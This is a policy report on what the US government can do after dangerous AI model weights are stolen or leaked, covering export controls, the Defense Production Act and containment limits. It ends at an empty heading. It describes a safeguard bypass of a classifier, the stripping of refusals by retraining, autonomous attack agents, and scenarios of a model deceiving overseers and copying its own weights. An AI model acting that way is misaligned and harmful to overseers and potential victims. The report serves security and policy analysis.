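# What the US government can still do after dangerous AI model weights leak or are stolen

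## How model weights escape, and three cases to reason with

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weight files and suitable computers can usually run the model. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. While only the developer has the weights, the US government can order that one company to restrict the model or switch it off. Once someone has copied the files elsewhere, an order to the company won't stop that copy from running. The government's options then depend mostly on how many copies exist, where they are and who has them.

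### What the files contain and what it takes to use them

Training starts with a network whose weights are close to random numbers. The developer runs a large amount of text through it and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly. By the end, billions of weights represent what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in four to five hours.

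Model weights are worth stealing because they are the product of nearly everything the developer paid for. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can use such a model without the computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements needed to reproduce it, and pays only for inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly five dollars for 750,000 words. These figures are old, and a thief using a few chips inefficiently would pay more, but running a stolen model would still cost far less than training one even if the estimates are well off.

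RAND named only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, is hard to keep secret because many employees know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Computing power is needed because the weights have to sit in the memory of the chips that do the calculation. With 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, a two-terabyte model needs at least twenty chips working together. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the model but makes it somewhat worse. Even then, most home computers can't run a frontier model, but a state or a group that can rent servers can.

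Some safeguards also stop working when a model is copied. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, which puts the refusal into the weights. They also use software on their own servers to screen requests and answers, have staff look into suspicious accounts, and ban users. A copied file includes none of these outside checks. Anthropic used checks of this kind when it found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts.

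A leaked or stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but someone with the file can remove them through further training or a technique called abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on downloadable models are "effectively meaningless". That is a slight overstatement, since an unskilled user who runs the unaltered file will still meet refusals. But it takes only one skilled person to remove them and share the altered model.

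### Five things that people call a leak

In a theft, somebody copies the weights without permission, either by breaking in or by misusing access they have through their job. In an accidental leak, the developer exposes the files by mistake, for example on a badly configured server, or a partner passes them on. The law treats these events differently, but both leave a person, company or state outside the developer with a working copy. This report calls that party a holder.

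Deliberate release also has that result, on a larger scale, because the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight releases. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave them an example. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, it investigated with open-weight models, because the guardrails on Claude models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

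In distillation, a company trains a new model on another model's outputs, which copies abilities without copying the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances by Chinese companies, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A distilled model may still gain a dangerous ability, and an order to the American developer would not affect it, but there is no stolen file to look for because the original weights never left the developer.

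Unauthorized use leaves attackers with even less. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers send their work through a model that someone else runs and pays for. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. One group sent it complete instructions for an agent that would run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, scanning for targets, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency miners. Such an agent could do serious harm, but the attackers have only a stolen password or a route to an open server, and they lose the model as soon as its owner cuts off that access.

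So theft, accidental leak and open release put a working copy outside the developer's control, while distillation and unauthorized use do not.

The word "working" matters in that definition because a thief might take an encrypted file without its key. That thief may have the chips and the architecture on RAND's list of needs but still lacks the weights, because the file is unreadable without the key. The weights have not escaped yet, but the stolen file will still open with the old key even if the developer issues a new key for its own copy. If the thief gets the old key a year later, the thief becomes a holder. Encryption also gives no protection against an attacker who reads the weights from a server's memory, where the model needs them in usable form.

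A partial copy is harder to judge. The model passes its calculations through many layers in order, so a large gap in the middle can reduce the output to nonsense. A smaller gap may only make the model worse, and a thief with computing power and data might retrain the missing part for much less than the original training cost. The share of bytes stolen is therefore a poor measure of the risk, which depends on whether the holder can get the dangerous ability out of the fragment, now or after a repair they can afford. Until the developer has tested this on an identical fragment, an official would be prudent to assume that a large one works.

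### Which models are dangerous, and who would want them

The theft of most models would cause little more than a commercial loss. Here, a dangerous model is one that can give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or carry out harmful actions largely by itself.

The evidence for these is uneven. Part of the evidence on biology is that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This is weaker evidence than a novice succeeding would be. Cyberattacks using AI have already happened. The same report cites companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm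 Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. On autonomous action, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were being tested at the time and had not been stolen.

Criminal groups can already buy anonymous access to a model through LLMjacking, which bills the victim for their use. Stealing the weights would give a group permanent access, since no provider could ban its account, and would let it remove the model's refusals. But the group would have to find and pay for chips to run the model, so it might do better to sell the files. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hastily written blog post, Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts the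 figure because a stolen model would soon lose its value if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Banerjee also thinks a thief would make no money by selling public access, because the original developer could serve its model more cheaply.

A state has a different motive for stealing weights, since running its own copy keeps its questions hidden from an American company. According to Banerjee, the most valuable target is an unreleased model that the developer uses internally, especially one that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to help develop the next model. The state also has good reason not to publish the weights, because doing so would reveal the theft. The developer could recognize its own model, for instance by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a particular way.

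An insider may act for either of these buyers or out of a belief that everyone should have the model. Unlike other thieves, an insider already has access. In one related case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Banerjee adds the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its own weights to an unmonitored cluster of computers.

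### The public record of escapes

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Deliberate theft by a hostile actor is much harder to find in public sources, and Alper wrote in October 2026 that few cases are known.

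Letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, prompted Alper's report. Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked them to describe their defenses. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead. In the letters, he did not allege that any attempt had succeeded.

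Other incidents at the large developers did not reach the weights, by the companies' accounts. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4; OpenAI said the intruder had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole staff. The Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI's main code repository, which the company says does not contain the weights. In late October 2026 a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic user records.

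An OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was arrested that same month. The charge concerns a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have since alleged that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many touching on possible trade secrets, and that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported that he was free on bond by 25 November. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly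 accessed or taken weights, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, but this does not show that such theft is rare. A company has commercial reasons to describe a breach narrowly, and it can only report what it has noticed. The theft that would matter most, by a capable state that keeps the copy to itself, is also the least likely to become public.

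### Three test cases

Since real examples are so few, it helps to fix some hypothetical ones and try every government action on each of them.

In the traced-copy case, an intruder has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, and within hours investigators trace the only stolen copy to a computer in the United States. American courts have authority over that computer, but investigators have little time to act. Two terabytes can move so quickly that there may be a second copy by the evening.

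The foreign-held copy is one that a state, or a group it shelters, keeps secret and runs on computers abroad. The US government may suspect the theft but be unable to prove it or identify the building where the computers are. American court orders don't bind the people who run them.

In the public leak, someone posts the weights on a file-sharing network. People in many countries download them before anyone reacts, and nobody has a list of who they are. Some are just curious and will never run the model. Others alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then post their versions too.

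In any of these cases, the government can aim for containment or mitigation. Containment means stopping a leaked model from being copied further or run, for example by seizing the computer in the case of the traced copy. Mitigation means reducing the harm others do with a model they can already run, for example by repairing the software flaws it would exploit in a hospital's network. The two aims call for different agencies and different measures of success. Containment of the public leak fails if even one person willing to repost the model keeps a working copy, while each hospital that repairs its software in time is safer no matter how many copies exist.

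## What the government can do while one company holds the model

All three test cases begin after the weights have leaked or been stolen. Before that, the government can act through the developer, which can change or stop its service for all users at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching them off for every customer.

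### What a developer can change

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways a developer can restrict a model after releasing it. The developer can restrict who uses the model, for example by blocking an account or serving only approved customers. It can limit how much the model is used, for example by capping the number of answers per hour. It can remove or weaken features, which includes filtering the model's answers and reducing how much text it can take in at once. It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones. Finally, it can shut the model down by taking it off the market or destroying it.

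The right choice depends on how the model does harm. Filtering suits dangerous biological or chemical designs, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. A cap on volume would do little to stop that attacker, but it would slow a campaign that needs thousands of messages a day, such as one spreading false information.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. A company raises its cap on requests, and users build AI agents that can now run without interruption. Journalists discover that an opposition group is using such agents to destabilize a small country's government. Other agents, run by unknown people, are stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. The company restores the cap for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and tells its customers and the relevant federal agencies. It then spends several months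 identifying the attackers before it lifts the cap again. The company can restrict the attackers before it knows who they all are because they all use its service.

Shutting a model down is simple by comparison, but it hurts every customer who depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues offer the milder measures partly for that reason. They also warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety may lose business to a less careful competitor, so a developer may wait longer than it should. A government order takes the decision away from the developer, but competitors can still take its customers if the order covers only one company.

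Deleting a model's weights goes further than withdrawing the model, which the developer can bring back once it has a fix. Deletion throws away most of what the developer spent on training, and it works only if the developer knows where every copy is, including backups and copies on a partner's servers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners that have access to the weights, and they limit their scheme to models whose access the developer or another supplier can control. They call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly published models.

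### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

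Researchers at Amazon got past them by prompting Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the Amazon report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

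The order still allowed American citizens to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services also lost access.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic tested the claims in the Amazon report, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit. If these results are right, the order cut off help that people could still get from a Chinese model, which the government could not restrict by writing to Anthropic.

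But Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the bypass minor, and officials had some reason to worry about a worse one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a technique that defeated those safeguards entirely could give the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said no tester had found such a technique, but that someone probably would eventually. Anthropic and the officials disagreed mainly over whether a small bypass justifies withdrawing a model while people look for a bigger one. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

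The restrictions came off in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the order as it applied to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards. This order makes sense because Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a short list of known users, while Fable 5 had to be safe enough for people Anthropic didn't know.

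Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 against the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) described the fix as a single safety filter tuned to block one technique. The fix did not make the model safe against other bypasses, and Anthropic did not claim that it had.

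On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export or transfer either model, including to foreign nationals in the United States (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

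Each step went through Anthropic, which received the letter, cut off its customers, trained the filter, put it in front of the model and turned the service back on. Commerce did not have to find any users or search any computers. It also did not have to decide in advance what fix would be sufficient, because the model stayed off while Commerce and Anthropic worked that out.

The government also got another developer to restrict a model without a published order. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, the government asked it to limit the model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for cooperation on new models. Mayer Brown quotes a developer describing its limited release on 26 June as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Requests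 like this are easier to refuse than orders, but Anthropic had just lost its newest products, which gave other developers good reason to agree.

### How export controls reach a model

The letter to Anthropic was an export-control order. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company may need a license to send a controlled item abroad, move it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user within a foreign country. It may also need one to reveal controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules call this a "deemed export" because they treat it as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

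The Commerce Department usually publishes its export controls, and exporters check their products against them. It can also privately inform one company by letter that certain transactions now need a license. The department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. These letters suit an emergency because they can take effect as soon as the company receives them. But because they are private, other developers can't tell what they would have to do to avoid one.

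The June letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. Under the 2018 Act, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the EAR, it can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it sees problems with applying either power to a model that customers use over the internet.

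One problem is that the 2018 Act defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of something, and the EAR have a similar test. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly qualifies, because the engine is a controlled item and the blueprint shows how to make it. The June letter did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. Commerce could answer that a model which writes working attacks is information necessary for making cyberweapons, but it would have to name the controlled items.

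It is harder to say whether export controls cover remote access, because a customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was then considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that authority.

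The order was also broad. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for foreigners everywhere, including citizens of close allies. Just Security saw no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the Department of War's decision in February 2026 to designate the company a supply chain risk. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's powers under the statute. Commerce dropped the license requirement 18 days after imposing it, leaving a court very little time to rule first.

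Most of these doubts would matter less if Commerce had forbidden Anthropic to send the weight files abroad, because sending a file to another country is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a question is. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already put controls on weights, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The EAR therefore give the government a stronger legal basis for keeping the files in the country than for deciding who may use the model, at least until someone publishes the weights, because the regulations exclude published material.

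Even if every legal doubt were settled in the government's favor, export controls would not cover an American citizen using the model in the United States. The June order caused a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that had verified every customer's nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans, including criminals.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

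To control domestic use, the government would need a power over American business. The closest of its general economic powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to direct industry toward military needs. (The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, covers foreign transactions, and the president's emergency powers over communications apply to networks.) Only Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act's original seven survive, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let Title II, the power to requisition property, expire in 1953, so the Act gives the president no general power to seize a dangerous model or the servers that hold it.

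The remaining powers in the Defense Production Act are more useful for getting work done than for stopping it. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a defense contract and complete it ahead of other customers' orders. The government could use this to make a cloud company supply isolated servers at once, or to move the government's safety testing to the front of a developer's queue. Title III lets the government support industry financially, which could help pay for more secure data centers.

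Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of certain powerful models to report who possessed the weights, how the weights were protected and what the developers had found in safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials can't restrict a model through such reports, but they need to know where the weights are before locking them down.

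It is much less clear that the government could use Title I to make a company stop serving a model. The title also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and the Commerce Department's rules provide for allocation orders that require a company to refrain from an activity. A government lawyer could argue that access to a model is a service, and that the president may allocate all of it to defense and none to the public. But the allocation power exists to get scarce things to the people who need them for defense, and a shutdown may not do that. The Act also bars the president from using these powers to control general distribution in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense. A developer could reply that a model that can answer millions of people at once is not scarce.

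These powers are also temporary. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it in short steps to 30 September 2026. Congress appears to have renewed it again, but only until 11 December 2026. That date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a 2 August draft for a larger bill. Both chambers passed the bill, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and President Trump signed it on 2 September. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* confirms that the signed law extended various expiring authorities to 11 December, including one in the draft section right after the Defense Production Act's.

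A separate bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The law firm Haynes Boone says that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority status, although they can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already have it. A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One covers voluntary agreements among companies, which could help rival developers coordinate in an emergency. But a plan that depends on compulsory priority orders could fail if the emergency happens during a lapse.

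### The first 48 hours

The June order dealt with a model that was already on sale, but the government might also have to act on one that a company has never released. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's newest model is speeding up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it, break out of the company's secure systems and copy itself to a remote data center. Safety staff ask to slow the work, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor.

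Wasil and colleagues propose that, within 48 hours of detecting these warning signs, the government should halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. The president and senior advisers would make the decisions over the following weeks and years. Wasil and colleagues speculate that these officials might move such research into a secure national project and seek an agreement with China that each side could verify. If no agreement were possible, the officials might try to limit China's access to the computing power and research insights needed to build a similar system.

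The laws described above are poorly suited to the first of these steps. Export controls could bar a developer's foreign employees from the model, as the June letter did, and that might slow research considerably. But neither export controls nor the Defense Production Act clearly allows an official to order Americans to stop training a model in an American data center. Unless Congress passes a clearer law, a quick halt may depend on the developer's consent, and in this scenario its leaders have already refused their own staff.

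Securing the weights means preventing anyone from copying them and preventing the model from copying itself. In a related scenario about theft, Wasil and colleagues suggest locking down the data center that holds the files. For research on the most dangerous systems, they propose stronger measures, such as keeping the weights on isolated networks, disabling communication at the hardware level, and requiring security clearances for key staff. The developer would also have to account for backups and partners' copies, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy. It would be sensible to secure the weights before the halt is announced, or at the same time. Otherwise, an employee who opposes the halt or works for a foreign state would learn that time was running out while still having access to the files.

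The later steps depend on this one because they all take longer than copying a file. Experts might need a day to assemble and weeks to test the model, and talks with China could last for years. If a copy leaks or is stolen in the meantime, whoever has it can continue the research despite the halt. A national project would then start with a rival that already had the same model. An agreement with China might not be enough, because Wasil and colleagues write that after the weights spread, the government might need to coordinate with every actor that has them.

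While the weights are secure, the government can also correct its mistakes. Commerce may have overreacted to the Amazon report in June, but it could undo its order, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. If Commerce had done nothing and the bypass had turned out to be serious, it could have sent the same letter a few days later. The letter would have come too late for anyone already harmed, but it would still have cut off every user.

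## Why a leak removes most of those options

Suppose someone had stolen a copy of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before June 2026. The Commerce Department's letter would still have led Anthropic to switch off its service, but the copy would have kept running. Anthropic's new classifier would not have affected the copy, because it is separate from the weights. The hospitals, utilities and other defenders who relied on Anthropic would have lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks while the thief still had it.

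The same is true of milder measures such as blocking users and capping requests. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) calls the ability to use them "minimal or non-existent" when the weights are public.

A leak can also weaken the developer's control over its own service. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor users. A thief with the exact model could spend as long as necessary looking in private for ways to get past its trained refusals, then try them on the live service.

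### Two scenarios without a response plan

Wasil and colleagues wrote in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the government has substantially fewer ways to contain the threat from a dangerous model if its weights leak or are stolen. Elsewhere in the paper they put it more strongly, saying that the options "decrease dramatically" and that a national security crisis may then be impossible to avoid. They therefore treat protecting the weights as a precondition for many other federal responses.

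The theft scenario involves the same kind of model as the loss-of-control scenario, one that greatly speeds up AI research. This time the American developer is worried enough to plan a pause of at least a few months while it works on safeguards. Intelligence agencies have seen signs that foreign actors know about the model and may try to take it. The developer has invested heavily in security, but not enough to stop a state. A foreign power gets the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. It may lose control of those models or use them to attack other countries. The developer's pause prevents neither outcome because it slows down only the developer.

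In the other scenario, a less careful company finds that its new model has dangerous biological abilities. It adds safeguards and publishes the weights, although some of its own scientists doubt the safeguards will hold. Within a few months, someone discovers a cheap way around them. The model then makes it easier for people with less skill and money to develop biological weapons and get past suppliers' screening. The company can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

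Wasil and colleagues give each scenario sections on detection and prevention. To prevent theft, they suggest tighter security, diplomacy with the suspected attacker, and "defending forward", which means disrupting the attacker's cyber operations before they succeed. To prevent dangerous publication, they suggest that the government could forbid publishing certain models or require developers to show that the risk is acceptable. The loss-of-control scenario also has a section on response, which contains the 48-hour steps, but the theft and publication scenarios do not.

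Wasil and colleagues don't say what officials should do about a copy that is already abroad, which is a strange gap in a paper about emergencies. They list the five parts of the national preparedness goal, which are prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Some of their general recommendations would help after a leak, including an AI emergency office, written plans and regular drills. They also suggest announcing that the United States would treat an attempted theft of weights as a threat to its national security and "respond accordingly".

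Prevention still comes first in newer work. *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), begins its list of measures with securing weights against theft and sabotage.

### The argument in five premises

Wasil and colleagues mostly state their claim and give one short reason for it, that nobody can "unrelease" the weights. A fuller version of the argument needs five premises:

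1. Copies of the weights are cheap and perfect.
2. A holder needs nothing further from the developer.
3. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. The holders may be unknown or beyond US jurisdiction.
5. Containment requires stopping every holder, while harm requires only one.

If all five premises are true, the government can't contain the model by giving orders to the developer and has little chance of containing it by pursuing whoever has copies. How far each premise holds depends on the model and the leak.

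### How cheap and perfect the copies are

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can copy it in about 2.2 hours. The copy is identical and the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice that it was copied.

Everyone who receives a copy can pass it on. If each holder sent the file to one new person every 2.2 hours, one copy would become 1,024 in about 22 hours. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent make this easier, because people upload the pieces they already have while they download the rest.

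Meta's LLaMA spread this way. Meta offered the model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and about a week later it leaked on the online forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that people could soon get it through various BitTorrent download links. Someone had proposed adding one of those links to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Microsoft had even less time to stop the spread of WizardLM 2. Its researchers deleted the model a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

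Physical equipment is much easier to recall than leaked weights. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers installed despite official warnings. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace that equipment. The process was slow and expensive, but each piece was in one place and could not be copied while officials looked for it.

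However, a developer can make the first copy much harder to take. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying the weights trivial for someone with "unthrottled access", but a developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers. At ten megabits per second, one terabyte takes more than nine days to copy. At one megabit per second it takes about three months, which gives the developer many chances to notice.

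This is a good reason to limit the speed of outgoing data, but it doesn't help once a full copy has leaked, because the developer doesn't control the next holder's connection. A thief may also be able to shrink the model before sending it by storing each weight less precisely. The version of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024 had been shrunk this way, yet The Decoder reported that it equaled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early tests by users. The argument therefore applies to imperfect copies too, as long as they keep the dangerous ability.

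### Whether the holder still needs the developer

As RAND pointed out, a thief can use stolen weights for their own purposes. The LLaMA leak gave many people that ability at once. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia A100, a chip made for data centers. The computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. Meta meant to decide who could use LLaMA, but these users needed only the files and a computer.

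A model with a trillion parameters is about fifteen times larger than the largest LLaMA, so its holder would depend on whoever supplies the necessary chips and electricity. The government may be able to pressure those suppliers. But the premise is only about the developer, which may not be one of them.

Whoever holds the stolen weights does lose the developer's support. The developer's engineers know how to run the model efficiently, and they may have built software that lets it search the web or work on long tasks. The developer will also keep improving the version it sells, while the stolen copy stays as it was when it was stolen. For a business that wants the best available product, this could make the copy nearly worthless within a year.

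An attacker whose copy of the model can find a flaw in a water company's software can still find that flaw after the developer releases a better model. The danger falls when the water company fixes the software or when better defenses become common, neither of which depends on the copy's age. A capable holder could also improve the model without help, as the foreign power aims to do in Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario.

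The lack of updates is a safety problem. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt a fix. A holder who wants harmful answers has reason to keep the old version.

### How easily a holder can remove safeguards

Further training can remove a model's refusals, and Bengio and colleagues write that anyone who has the weights can also delete code that blocks misuse. The cost appears to be low. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee said someone could strip the safeguards from a new open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The model came from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified it as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far. An American developer had reported that the model could build complete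 software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committee's estimate is rough, but a state or an organized criminal group could easily pay ten times as much.

Developers may be able to avoid this problem by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The model may then never learn the harmful skill, so someone who removes its refusals would gain little. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defenses added after training. OpenAI used some filtering techniques for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in 2025. It also retrained the models for harm, as an attacker might, and reported that they did not reach its "high" capability thresholds.

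If a leaked model lacks the dangerous ability, the leak matters much less. But the models that attackers most want are the least likely to lack it. Filtering can remove useful abilities along with harmful ones, and the two are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both need to find flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to defenders because it was good at finding them. A well-funded holder could also try to teach a filtered model the missing material, although that takes suitable data and expertise. OpenAI's result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's tests of its own models, and Bengio and colleagues say that it is still hard to measure how well such safeguards would survive a real attack.

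A stolen model may be worse protected than one its developer chose to publish. A company preparing an open release knows that strangers will try to alter the model, so it can filter the training data and test the result first. The developer of a closed model may rely more on checks outside the weights. Bengio and colleagues say that stolen weights could therefore come without any of the protections that developers build into open releases.

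### Finding the holders and reaching them

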